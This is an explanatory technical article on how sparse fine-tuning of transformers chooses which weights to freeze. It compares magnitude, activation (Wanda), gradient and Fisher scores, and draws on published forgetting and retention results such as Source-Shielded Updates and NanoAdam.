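# Choosing which weights to freeze in sparse fine-tuning of transformers: magnitude, activation, gradient and Jacobian scores

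## What does it mean to freeze weights by importance?

Sparse fine-tuning adapts a trained neural network to a new task by changing some of its weights and holding the rest fixed, or frozen. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a network learns in training and that determine what it computes. Many sparse methods choose which weights to freeze by giving each one an importance score. Different scores measure different things, and the choice among them affects how much of its old ability the model keeps, how well it learns the new task, and how much memory and computing time the procedure takes.

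A large model normally goes through two rounds of training. Pretraining adjusts every weight using a huge and varied body of text or images. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on a much smaller dataset for a particular purpose, such as classifying drawings or writing in a language that the pretraining data barely covered. The data and abilities from before fine-tuning are called the source, and the new data and task are called the target.

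### Forgetting, and how to measure it

Fine-tuning on the target task often destroys some of the model's ability on the source task, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, attribute it to the tasks sharing weights, so that training on task B changes weights that matter for task A. They demonstrated it on a series of tasks using the same images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way for each task. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first task dropped once training moved to the second, and it fell further with later tasks. Training reduces a loss, which measures the model's errors on the current data. The second task's loss doesn't depend on the first task, so ordinary training does nothing to protect the weights that matter for it.

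Large language models show the same effect. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained English-language chat models on 200 million tokens (word fragments) of text in each of five languages, including Nepali and Igbo. When they updated every weight, performance on English tasks fell by an average of 20.3% for a model with 7 billion weights and 22.3% for one with 13 billion. In *Model-Dowser*, Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026) define forgetting more broadly to include lost performance on tasks that the model never trained on. Forgetting in this broader sense is harder to measure, and in practice almost everyone uses a handful of benchmarks.

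Retention is a fine-tuned model's performance on source tasks, and acquisition is its performance on the target task. The two should be judged together, because a model with every weight frozen has perfect retention but learns nothing. As Aguilar (2026) points out in *What Should We Freeze?*, a method that keeps old abilities by failing to learn the new task has not solved the problem. Aguilar taught the language model Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts at a learning rate chosen to stress retention. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, brought acquisition to 0.988 but cut retention from 0.577 to 0.263, close to the score of about 0.25 expected from guessing on the multiple-choice retention tests.

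To put both quantities into one number, several papers use the H-score, the harmonic mean of retention R and acquisition A:

H = 2RA / (R + A)

The H-score is the harmonic mean of retention and acquisition, so it is low if either is low. In one test, Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned NVILA-Lite-2B on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects. The model has about two billion weights and takes images and text as input. The researchers trained all 28 layers of its language component without freezing any of their weights. Retention, averaged over six benchmarks of questions about images, was 13.8, and acquisition was 92.3. The plain mean is 53.1, but the H-score is 2 × 13.8 × 92.3 / (13.8 + 92.3), or 24.0.

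Before fine-tuning, the model averaged about 62.3 on the six benchmarks and 22.2 on ImageNet-R, for a plain mean of 42.2 and an H-score of 32.7. Fine-tuning therefore raised the plain mean by about 11 points but lowered the H-score. The H-score seems the better guide here, given that the model lost more than three quarters of its accuracy on general questions about images. The result also depends on how many layers are trained. When the same experimenters trained only the last 20, full fine-tuning had an H-score of 35.2.

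The H-score has its own weakness because it assumes that both quantities run on the same scale, which is not true for image captioning. The usual captioning measure, CIDEr, rates how closely a generated caption matches human-written captions for the same image, and it can exceed 100. In one captioning test with another image-and-text model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Hwang and colleagues report an acquisition of 123.6 and a retention of about 59.1. The plain mean is 91.3 and the H-score is 79.9. If acquisition were an accuracy, capped at 100, the H-score could not exceed 74.3 at that level of retention. H-scores can still rank methods tested on the same captioning task, but the ranking gives extra weight to captioning gains, and averaging these H-scores with those from classification tasks would be misleading.

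Papers also define retention differently. Hwang's group averages scores across six benchmarks, while Aguilar uses the lowest score of three, which is a stricter test.

### What there is to freeze

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of blocks. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Because each block's input includes what earlier blocks added, changing one weight can alter the input to many later blocks.

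A typical block of a current language model has seven large weight matrices. Four belong to attention, the part that moves information between tokens. The query and key matrices determine how strongly each token draws on the others, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. The other three form the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The gate and up matrices expand the token's vector into a longer list of hidden features, and the down matrix returns it to its original length. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* that matrices of this kind hold around 99% of a large language model's weights.

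All seven compute Y = WX, where X holds the input features, W the weights and Y the output features. The values that flow through the network on a given input are called activations. Each weight is an entry of W. A row holds the weights used to compute one output feature, and a column holds the weights that multiply one input feature. Changing an entry changes its output feature by the size of that change times the input activation, so the same change has a larger effect where the input is large.

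A forward pass runs an input through the network to get an output. A backward pass then works back from the loss through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. Some importance scores need only a forward pass and others need both, which accounts for much of the difference in how much compute they require.

### The masked update

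Ordinary fine-tuning moves each weight w a small step against its gradient g, with a learning rate η that sets the size of the step. Sparse fine-tuning adds one factor:

w ← w − η · m · g

Here m is the weight's value in the mask, a table of zeros and ones with the same shape as the weight matrix. Suppose a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2.0 and the learning rate is 0.01. With m = 1 the weight moves to 0.48. With m = 0 it stays at 0.50, and it stays there for as long as the mask is in force. A frozen weight still takes part in every computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Parameter Selection for Efficient Fine-Tuning*, write the rule in this form, and so do Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Yourself is Important in Downstream Tuning Multimodal Large Language Model*, a survey of the field. (The rule covers plain gradient descent. Some widely used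 optimisers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would move a frozen weight even with its gradient at zero, so in practice the mask has to cover the whole step.)

The usual procedure is to score the weights, rank them, choose a cutoff to get the mask, and then train.

Scoring weights by their size requires only the weights themselves. Most other scores also need calibration data, a small sample run through the model beforehand. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 500 examples from the data originally used to train their models to follow instructions. Aguilar used 12 short English prompts. Hwang and colleagues' Model-Dowser, which scores each weight by its estimated effect on the model's output, uses 64 texts that the model itself generates from random starting tokens.

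Methods differ in which weights they rank against each other. Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, rank all the network's weights in one list. Hwang and colleagues rank the weights within each layer. Zhang and colleagues rank only the weights that feed into the same neuron against each other. They wanted every part of the network to be able to adapt, and a single list put most of the chosen weights in the top layers.

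The cut then fixes the update ratio, the fraction of candidate weights that training may change. Hwang and colleagues mostly use an update ratio of 0.1, which freezes 90% of the weights. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead report the frozen fraction, which is 50% by default. They also freeze whole columns, while most others freeze single entries. Readers comparing papers have to check which fraction each one reports.

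The mask can be static, fixed before training, or dynamic, recomputed during training. Sung and colleagues kept one mask for more than 100,000 training steps in some experiments. Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, update whichever weights are smallest at the time, which trains more of the network over a whole run than a static mask would.

### Train the high scores, or freeze them?

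The scores predate sparse fine-tuning, and most come from pruning, which shrinks a network by setting to zero the weights it can do without. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, defined a weight's saliency as the increase in error that follows from deleting it. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, estimates saliency from second derivatives of the error and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. They warned that deleting the smallest weights often removes the wrong ones. But second derivatives take a great deal of computation in large networks, and pruning by magnitude became standard. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) describes training a network, removing every connection below a threshold and retraining what is left. Sun and colleagues later proposed Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the strength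 of the input activation it receives, and which prunes large language models without retraining. The other source is continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty of (λ/2) · F · (w − w₀)² to the loss for every weight, where w₀ is the weight's value after the old task, λ sets how much the old task counts, and F is the weight's Fisher information on the old task, roughly its average squared gradient. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on weights that mattered more to the old task. When the penalty was equally strong for all weights, their network could not learn the second task properly, which is an early argument for ranking weights. A mask is the all-or-nothing version, which holds some weights fixed and lets the others change without penalty.

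In both traditions a high score marks a weight to keep as it is. Much of the fine-tuning literature does the opposite, training the highest-scoring weights and freezing the rest. Sung and colleagues, for example, also score weights by Fisher information, using nearly the same formula. They matched full fine-tuning on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, by updating 0.5% of the weights of BERT-large, a language model with 330 million weights. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) reports that training only the top 0.1% of weights by Fisher information recovered 85.21% of the improvement that full training gave on a mathematics benchmark, and training the top 5% recovered 98.82%. Zhang and colleagues, who select weights by the size of the gradient, trained an average of 0.36% of an image model's weights and reached a mean accuracy of 78.64% over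 24 tasks, against 70.36% for full fine-tuning. All of these figures measure how well the models learned the new tasks.

Training the most important weights and freezing the most important weights are not contradictory practices, because the first selects weights that are most useful for the target task and the second selects weights that matter most for the source task. Fisher information can be used for either, computed on target data to choose which weights to train or on source data to choose which to freeze. Calling a weight important therefore doesn't determine whether to train or freeze it unless the task is specified.

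| Work | Score | Data behind the score | Highest-scoring weights | Share of candidate weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sung and colleagues | Fisher information | target | train | 0.5% (GLUE) |
| Zhang and colleagues | gradient size | target | train | 0.36% on average |
| Kirkpatrick and colleagues | Fisher information | source | hold near old value | all, under a penalty |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Wanda, summed by column | source | freeze | 50% |
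| Hwang and colleagues | effect on output | text from the model itself | freeze | 10% in most tests |
| Zhou and colleagues | weight size | none | freeze | varies during training |

The share of weights trained, shown in the last column, also reflects each method's aim. Methods that look for useful weights to train tend to pick well under 1% of the network, since much of their purpose is to save storage. Methods that look for weights to protect leave far more of the network trainable.

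Zhou and colleagues describe a weakness in each aim. Weights with large target gradients may hold concepts that the source also relies on, so training them can cause forgetting. Weights that the source does not need may be useless for the target too, so training them may teach the model little. How often the two aims conflict probably depends on how similar the tasks are. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that two similar digit tasks relied on similar sets of weights throughout the network, while dissimilar tasks shared fewer in the early layers. If this also holds for large models, learning a target similar to the source would call for changes to many of the weights that a protective mask freezes, although smaller changes may be enough.

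The difference can be large in practice. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared their source-based mask with a method that keeps the half of the updates with the largest target gradients. On English chat and instruction-following tests, the 7-billion-weight model lost 5.9% with the source-based mask, 27.7% with the target-gradient method and 34.1% with full fine-tuning. The choice of data doesn't account for the whole gap between the two masks, because the source-based mask was static and froze whole columns, while the target-gradient mask was dynamic and worked on single entries.

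For scores that don't involve a loss, it is less clear whether to freeze the high-scoring or the low-scoring weights. In *Super-Tuning*, Ilin, Zmushko and Richtárik (2026) ranked weights by Wanda score, trained either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones, and compared accuracy on arithmetic problems. Training the lowest-scoring weights often worked better, but the better choice varied with model size and training schedule, and each result comes from a single run. They suggest that the pretrained computation may depend on the high-scoring weights, which would make changing them risky even when only the target task matters. Alternatively, they suggest, low-scoring weights may simply tolerate larger learning rates and so learn faster in a short run.

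## Does a weight's size show how much it matters?

The simplest importance score is a weight's magnitude, its absolute value |W|. A magnitude mask freezes the largest weights and trains the smallest. Computing the score requires no data or gradients, so the same mask can be used for every target task.

The argument for using a weight's size to judge its importance comes from pruning. Suppose a weight w reads an input feature whose values over the calibration data have norm ‖x‖ (the square root of the sum of their squares). Deleting the weight changes the layer's output by |w| · ‖x‖. Ilin and colleagues prove this result in squared form. If every input feature had the same norm, ranking weights by magnitude would therefore match ranking them by how much deleting each one changes the layer's output.

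In large language models, a few features have much larger norms than the rest, which is why Wanda takes activations into account. Suppose a weight of 0.01 multiplies a feature with norm 50, and a weight of 0.1 multiplies a feature with norm 1. Deleting the smaller weight changes the output by 0.5, and deleting the larger one changes it by 0.1. A magnitude mask would still protect the larger weight first.

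### The same function with different weights

Even with equal inputs, a weight's size depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a gated feed-forward block, hidden feature j is

h_j = SiLU(g_j · x) × (u_j · x)

where g_j and u_j are row j of the gate and up matrices, and SiLU is a smooth function that flattens negative values towards zero. The block then adds h_j × d_j to the residual stream, where d_j is column j of the down matrix. Multiply every weight in u_j by a positive number c, and h_j becomes c times as large. Divide every weight in d_j by c, and the product h_j × d_j is the same as before. The network gives the same output for every input.

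Rescaling does change the magnitude ranking. Suppose u_j has a weight of 0.02, d_j has a weight of 0.05, and the mask freezes everything above 0.04. The up weight is trained and the down weight is frozen. Multiplying u_j by c = 4 and dividing d_j by c changes the two weights to 0.08 and 0.0125, so the up weight is now frozen and the down weight is trained.

Kim (2026) proves this symmetry for gated blocks in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. Each hidden feature has its own c, so a block with 10,000 hidden features has 10,000 scales that can change without affecting the output. Similarly, scaling up the query matrix can be offset by scaling down the key matrix, and the same is true of the value and output matrices. The gate matrix can't be rescaled this way, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains, because multiplying the input of SiLU by c does not multiply its output by c. Ranking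 each row separately works for the up matrix, where c multiplies a whole row, but not for the down matrix, where each row contains one weight from every column and every column has its own c.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether the weights have been rescaled. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) trained the image classifier ResNet-18, pruned it, reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained. When they randomly rescaled the trained network before pruning, magnitude pruning chose a different mask and accuracy fell sharply. For each weight, the score they propose multiplies the weight sizes along every path through the network that includes it, then adds up the products. Rescaling cancels out of those products, so the mask stays the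 same. But without rescaling, the two scores gave equal accuracy when 10% to 80% of the weights were pruned.

Ordinary training may keep the scales of paired weights fairly even. Kim calculated the rescaling factors that would give paired matrices equal norms in eight public text and image models, and they ranged only from 0.837 to 1.077. That measurement covers whole matrices, not individual hidden features, and none of the eight is a current generative language model. Some compression methods deliberately rescale paired weights to make a model easier to store at low precision. A magnitude mask computed after this rescaling could differ from the original model's mask even if the two models behave identically.

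### Small weights as spare capacity

Liao, Meng and Monz (2023), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning without Introducing New Latency*, based their method, PaFi, on the idea that large weights hold most of what a model learned in pretraining, so the small ones might be available for new tasks. They reasoned that the weights most important to pretraining carry general knowledge of language, which helps with any later task, so fine-tuning should not change them. PaFi trains the smallest weights in each matrix, plus the normalisation layers, which keep activations in a steady range.

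On the GLUE language tasks, PaFi matched full fine-tuning's average score of 89.3 while training 0.5% of RoBERTa-large's weights. Sung and colleagues' Fisher mask averaged 88.0 with the same share of weights. Liao and colleagues also compared training small weights with other choices on three tasks: WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible).

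| Weights trained | WiC | RTE | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 72.6 | 88.8 | 92.0 |
| Largest | 72.9 | 84.1 | 90.0 |
| Middle | 72.7 | 83.8 | 90.0 |
| Random | 71.9 | 84.5 | 91.0 |

The smallest weights did clearly better only on RTE. On COPA the difference is within the variation between runs, and on WiC the largest weights did slightly better. All these scores measure performance on the target task. They support the claim that small weights can learn, as do Ilin and colleagues' arithmetic tests, but they don't show that freezing the large weights protects the model's existing abilities.

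Zhou and colleagues suggest that small weights learn well because the largest gradients in fine-tuning tend to fall on them. They fully fine-tuned BERT-base, a language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and ViT-Large, an image transformer, to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They plotted the size of each weight against the size of its gradient. The points formed a rough hyperbola, with the largest gradients on small weights and only small gradients on large ones, except in the final classification layer, which starts from random values. When they trained the image model from scratch, the points formed a rounder cloud at first and moved towards the hyperbola later. They suggest that large weights already encode useful features and so need to change less, and that large models have enough spare weights to adapt without changing them.

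To measure the pattern, they took the 0.01% of weights with the largest gradients and divided their median size by the maximum size among the 80% with the smallest gradients. They took a lower ratio to mean a stronger link between large gradients and small weights. In selected attention layers, the ratio ranged from 0.04 to 0.20 in ViT-Tiny and from 0.009 to 0.07 in the much larger ViT-Large. But a median divided by a maximum will usually be well below 1 even if weights and gradients are unrelated. If they were unrelated and the weights were normally distributed, the ratio would be about 0.15 for matrices of ViT-Tiny's size and 0.13 for ViT-Large's. The ViT-Tiny figures are therefore weak evidence. The ViT-Large figures are low enough to suggest a real link, although a few unusually large weights would also lower the ratio.

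Part of the pattern could come from scale alone. Kim shows that multiplying one side of a pair by c divides its gradients by c, so weight times gradient stays constant. Weights that do similar work at different scales would then lie along a hyperbola, whatever the model had learned. The link between small weights and large gradients is also imperfect. In ViT-Large, the smallest 10% of weights did not include all of the top 0.001% by gradient, so a mask of small weights is not just a way to approximate a mask of large gradients with less compute.

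### What NanoAdam does, and what it preserves

Zhou and colleagues' NanoAdam is a variant of the optimiser Adam, which sets each weight's step from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. NanoAdam saves memory by training only the smallest weights and keeping running averages only for those. It reselects the weights at fixed intervals, every 100 steps in the ViT-Large tests.

They re-select because the small weights and the weights with large gradients only partly overlap, and changing the selection lets more of the useful weights be updated. In a test with BERT-base on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, a static mask did as well at first, but the dynamic mask finished with lower training loss and higher accuracy. They don't re-select at every step because that would take more computation and interrupt Adam's running averages. They didn't test whether re-selection affects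 forgetting.

NanoAdam also worked at higher learning rates than the standard optimiser, AdamW. With ViT-Large on CIFAR-10, AdamW did best at a learning rate of 0.0001 and much worse at 0.001, where NanoAdam did best. Training fewer weights does not fully explain this, because on the film reviews, a mask of the same size that picked weights with large gradients failed to converge at 0.001.

To test forgetting, Zhou and colleagues trained image models on CIFAR-10 and then on Flowers102, which has photographs of 102 kinds of flower. They then put the original classification layer back and tested the models on CIFAR-10 again.

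| Model | Optimiser and share trained at a time | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | AdamW, all | 99.30 | 98.61 | 92.51 |
| ViT-Large | NanoAdam, 0.1% | 99.37 | 99.35 | 98.13 |
| ResNet101 | AdamW, all | 97.72 | 29.59 | 52.97 |
| ResNet101 | NanoAdam, 1% | 96.32 | 83.77 | 81.52 |
| ResNet18 | AdamW, all | 95.63 | 27.59 | 56.58 |
| ResNet18 | NanoAdam, 1% | 92.52 | 64.17 | 70.67 |

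The large differences are in the two ResNets, which are convolutional networks. ViT-Large, the only transformer here, lost just 0.69 points to forgetting when trained with AdamW, so NanoAdam had almost no room to improve. Each result appears to come from a single run.

The comparison also mixes the effects of training small weights and training few weights. A third optimiser, MicroAdam, picks weights with large gradients, and it caused about as much forgetting as AdamW, or more. But its selection shifts so much that in one BERT-base run it changed over 90% of the weights, while NanoAdam left more than 80% untouched. Comparing against a random mask of the same size would separate the two effects. Zhou and colleagues report this comparison only for learning the new task, where training small weights worked better than training random ones, and training the largest weights worked worst.

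A better control comes from Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn from Downstream and Be Yourself in Multimodal Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned the image-and-text model VILA1.5-3B to write captions, training half of the candidate weights each time, and averaged its scores on four source benchmarks. Before fine-tuning the average was 61.4. After fine-tuning on one caption dataset, it was 52.5 when they trained the smallest weights, 51.7 with a random half, 47.0 with the largest gradients and 47.0 with every weight. A second dataset gave 51.1 for the smallest weights and 50.2 for the random half. Most of the benefit over full fine-tuning came from freezing half the weights, and choosing them by size added less than one point. (The random scores are identical to those Huang and colleagues report for a method that draws new random blocks of weights at every step, so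 the masks may differ in more than which weights they select.)

### Safe to delete, safe to change?

Whatever a weight's starting value, moving it by δ changes the layer's output by |δ| · ‖x‖, where x is the weight's input. If a weight of 0.001 and a weight of 1 have the same input, moving each by 0.05 changes the output by the same amount. Pruning shows that a network can often do without its smallest weights, but this doesn't mean training can safely change them, because deleting a weight moves it only by its own size, while training can move it any distance.

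NanoAdam probably moves its selected weights by much more than their own size. Suppose the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The smallest 0.1% then lie within 0.000025 of zero. Adam's first step moves a weight by about the learning rate, almost regardless of the size of its gradient. With the learning rate of 0.001 used for ViT-Large on CIFAR-10, that step would move each selected weight at least 40 times as far as setting it to zero would.

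Zhou and colleagues point out that NanoAdam moved ViT-Large a shorter total distance from its pretrained weights than AdamW did, 0.68 against 0.83. But NanoAdam moved far fewer weights to cover that distance. If the same 0.1% had stayed selected throughout, each would have moved, on average, roughly 26 times as far as a weight under AdamW. Re-selection spreads the movement over more weights and stops training those that have outgrown the cutoff, though it leaves them at their new values. In one language task, NanoAdam started slowly and later overtook AdamW. Zhou and colleagues explain this by saying that small weights have little effect on the output at first and more as training goes on. If so, the model comes to depend on weights it could have done without at the start.

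Their theoretical argument doesn't settle the question either. They prove that a two-layer network that has learned one task can learn an extra neuron by training just one small neuron. But they define the old representation as preserved whenever the largest neurons stay fixed, so preservation follows from the definition. The argument also holds only if small weights belong to small neurons, which is true in their setting because training keeps the two layers in balance, but rescaling would break that balance.

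When a pair of matrices is out of balance, the smaller weights can be riskier to change. If one matrix is divided by c and its partner multiplied by c, any given change to the shrunken matrix has c times the effect. Adam's step size is largely independent of the gradient's scale, so its steps stay the same size and are now too large for the shrunken matrix. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) rescaled matrix pairs in a saved language model with 124 million weights, then resumed training. The edit barely changed the loss at the restart, but final perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 3.78 higher than in the unedited run. Rebalancing the pairs during training reduced that gap to within 0.02. Kim trained all the weights, so the experiment did not test magnitude masks. A direct test would change small and large weights by equal amounts and compare the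 damage to source tasks, but nobody appears to have published one.

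## What does adding activations to the score change?

Unlike a magnitude mask, the Wanda score accounts for how active each weight's input is. Computing it takes one forward pass over a small set of calibration data. In pruning, this information clearly helps identify weights that a language model needs. The evidence from fine-tuning is newer, and its findings depend on whether researchers measured what the model retained or what it learned.

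### Where the score comes from

Take a layer Y = WX, where each row of X holds one input feature's values over all the calibration tokens. Set a single weight, W_kq, to zero and call the new matrix W′. The two matrices differ in one entry, so the change in the output, (W − W′)X, is zero everywhere except in row k. There it equals W_kq times row q of X. Adding up the squares gives

‖(W − W′)X‖² = W_kq² · ‖X_q‖²

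The Wanda score is the square root of this, |W_kq| · ‖X_q‖, which ranks the weights in the same order. Ilin and colleagues give an example with three output features and two input features. The rows of W are (3, −2), (−2, 4) and (1, −6), and the two inputs have norms of 5 and 1, so the scores are (15, 2), (10, 4) and (5, 6). The weight −6 ranks first by magnitude but third by Wanda score, and the smallest weight, 1, ranks above the weight 4.

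Inputs in large language models can be far more uneven than this. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in models with more than about six billion weights, a few features are around 100 times larger than typical ones, and setting them to zero badly damages predictions. When they deleted half of LLaMA-7B's weights by magnitude, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 59.99% to 46.94%. Deleting half by Wanda score lowered it to 54.21%. In the 65-billion-weight version, accuracy fell from 66.97% to 62.74% with magnitude and to 66.67% with the Wanda score.

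Adding activations also removes much of the magnitude score's dependence on arbitrary scale. Suppose again that we multiply row u_j of the up matrix by c and divide column d_j of the down matrix by c. The hidden feature between them becomes c times as large, so the Wanda scores of the weights in d_j stay the same. The scores in u_j grow by a factor of c, but they all belong to one row, so their order within that row doesn't change. The rescaling therefore leaves the Wanda mask unchanged if weights are ranked within each row, but may change it if they are ranked across the whole matrix.

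Sun's group had a different reason for ranking each row separately. It gave better pruned language models, though it made no such difference for image classifiers. *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ranking by row was slightly worse when the remaining weights were adjusted after pruning. The same paper uses a rescaling that makes ranking by magnitude equivalent to ranking by Wanda score. It divides each input feature by its norm and multiplies the weights applied to that feature by the same norm.

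### What it leaves out

The derivation deletes one weight at a time, but a mask covers millions of weights at once, and their effects can cancel or add up. Suppose two weights in the same row have input features that are always equal. If the weights are 1 and −1, deleting either one changes the output, but deleting both changes nothing. If both are 1, the squared change in the output is four times as large when both are deleted as when one is, while adding the separate effects would predict twice as large. The pruning method SparseGPT accounts for these correlations between inputs, which requires inverting a large matrix. Sun's group show that SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of the Wanda score when the correlations are ignored.

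Wanda's bigger omission is everything that happens after the layer. It estimates how deleting a weight changes the output of a single layer, while Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from the 1980s, estimates the change in the whole network's training loss. Two weights that each change the layer's output by 0.5 get the same Wanda score, even if later layers amplify one change and the other has no effect on the model's final output. In one captioning test, adding a factor for the effect on the final output raised Hwang and colleagues' H-score by 2.2 points at an update ratio of 0.1, but by only 0.6 at 0.5.

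Fine-tuning changes weights instead of deleting them, and the effect of a given change depends on the input, not on the weight's starting size. This directly justifies using the activation factor in the Wanda score to choose which weights to freeze, whereas the magnitude factor is mostly carried over from pruning. Ilin's group similarly warn that the score used in their own method is a convenient way to order weights, not a criterion for finding the best ones to fine-tune.

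### Freezing the columns that matter to English

Yamaguchi and colleagues' Source-Shielded Updates (SSU) is the most direct test of Wanda as a freezing score. It is meant for a developer who has a chat model that works well in English and wants to adapt it to a language for which there is only ordinary text, with no example conversations. Training on that text teaches the model the language but can ruin its ability to chat and follow instructions. Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that gradients computed on the new text would be a poor guide to which weights to protect, because the text contains nothing like a conversation.

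SSU has three stages:

1. Run 500 examples of up to 2,048 tokens each from the model's original instruction-tuning data through the model, and compute a Wanda score for every weight outside the input and output vocabulary layers, which stay fully trainable.
2. Add up the scores in each column of each weight matrix, and freeze the half of the columns with the highest totals.
3. Train on the new language, with the mask fixed throughout.

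All the weights in a column read the same input feature, so the total for column j is ‖X_j‖ · Σ|W_ij|, the norm of the input times the summed size of the weights that read it. An input feature gets protected if it is very active, if many large weights use it, or both. (A version that ranked columns by input activation alone kept English about as well, which fits the argument that the magnitude half matters less.)

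Yamaguchi's group say they freeze columns because a frozen column leaves one output feature unchanged. In Y = WX, however, that describes a frozen row. Freezing a column fixes how the layer uses one input feature, and every output feature can still change through the trainable columns. The mask also applies only to the gradients, so weight decay could still shrink the frozen weights by up to about 0.3% over a full run, which is probably too little to matter.

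The researchers adapted the 7- and 13-billion-weight chat versions of OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public, each separately to Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. All five languages are at least 840 times rarer than English in Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied most of OLMo 2's pretraining text.

The baselines for SSU were full fine-tuning and three other methods. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on for each matrix, the product of two narrow matrices. HFT picks whole matrices at random, about half of the model, and trains only those. GMT is the dynamic method that keeps only the half of the updates with the largest target gradients.

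On eight English tasks, the smaller model lost an average of 3.4% of its original score with SSU and 20.3% with full fine-tuning. The larger model lost 2.8% with SSU and 22.3% with full fine-tuning. The tasks cover chat, instruction following, arithmetic, safety, summarisation, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The smaller model's average loss with the other methods, calculated in the same way from published scores, was about 6% with AdaLoRA, 11% with HFT and 17% with GMT.

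The table shows the average loss on the four chat and instruction-following tests, and two measures of how well the models learned the new languages. The translation score (chrF++) measures how closely a translation from English matches a reference, and the reading comprehension score is the percentage of four-option questions answered correctly.

| Method | Chat loss, 7B | Chat loss, 13B | Translation, 7B | Translation, 13B | Reading, 7B | Reading, 13B |
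|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 20.1 | 22.4 | 33.4 | 37.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 34.1% | 32.3% | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.3 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA | 9.0% | 6.1% | 19.9 | 23.0 | 31.8 | 36.5 |
| HFT | 18.0% | 15.1% | 29.8 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 47.6 |
| GMT | 27.7% | 26.3% | 30.9 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 47.3 |
| SSU | 5.9% | 4.7% | 31.0 | 34.1 | 40.3 | 48.6 |

SSU kept the most English ability and learned the new languages about as well as full fine-tuning did. Activations seem important to this result, because ranking the columns by weight size alone led to a 23.0% loss in chat performance for the smaller model. In Aguilar's experiments with invented facts, freezing by Wanda score also kept more of the old ability than full fine-tuning did, and the models learned the facts about equally well.

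Nearly three quarters of SSU's drop in chat performance with the smaller model comes from one test, AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model compares the answers with GPT-4's. SSU's score on that test fell from 32.6 to 27.0. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit, fell only from 67.5 to 66.9. Full fine-tuning lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 10.4 and the IFEval score to 45.6.

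The results for learning are uneven as well. In translation from English, the smaller model did better with SSU than with full fine-tuning for Hausa (42.6 against 38.6) and Nepali, slightly better for Igbo, and worse for Kyrgyz and Amharic (9.0 against 12.1). Most of the visible learning is in translation; on a general knowledge test in the new languages, SSU raised the smaller model's accuracy from 30.4% to 33.3%, when guessing would give about 25%.

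Some of what looks like forgetting is the model answering in the wrong language. When Yamaguchi's group asked in English how to look after a wooden table, an HFT model trained on Igbo switched between English and Igbo from the first sentence of its reply. On AlpacaEval 2, 16.9% of the smaller GMT models' answers mixed in another language or abandoned English, compared with 6.4% for HFT and 1.0% for SSU. Such models may still retain the knowledge needed to answer, so a drop in chat score could overstate how much they have lost.

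AdaLoRA is the closest competitor on retention, but it barely learned the new languages, which may be partly due to its learning rate. Yamaguchi's group used 0.00005 for every method and didn't tune it for each one, to save computing time. Ilin's group did tune the rate in their arithmetic experiments, and found that full fine-tuning did best at 0.00005 but ordinary LoRA needed a rate two to twenty times as high. AdaLoRA might have learned more, and perhaps forgotten more, at a higher rate.

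Yamaguchi's group also varied the share of columns they froze when training the smaller model on Igbo, from none to 87.5%. With more freezing, the model generally kept more of its English ability but learned Igbo less well, and its general knowledge in Igbo dropped sharply once they froze more than 37.5%. They suggest freezing at least 60% if English matters most, and less than 40% if the new language does.

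Chat scores fall less when training is shorter. With a tenth as much Igbo text (20 million tokens), the average loss, calculated from those scores, is about 17% for full fine-tuning, 4% for SSU and 2% for AdaLoRA. But AdaLoRA's score for translation into Igbo fell from 23.0 to 16.7, while SSU's rose to 28.9 and full fine-tuning's to 30.9.

In a test on the newer Olmo 3, again with Igbo, SSU learned slightly less than full fine-tuning. Its average gain in Igbo was 17.3%, compared with about 21% calculated from the scores for full fine-tuning. It lost 1.1% on the English tasks, while full fine-tuning lost 5.9%.

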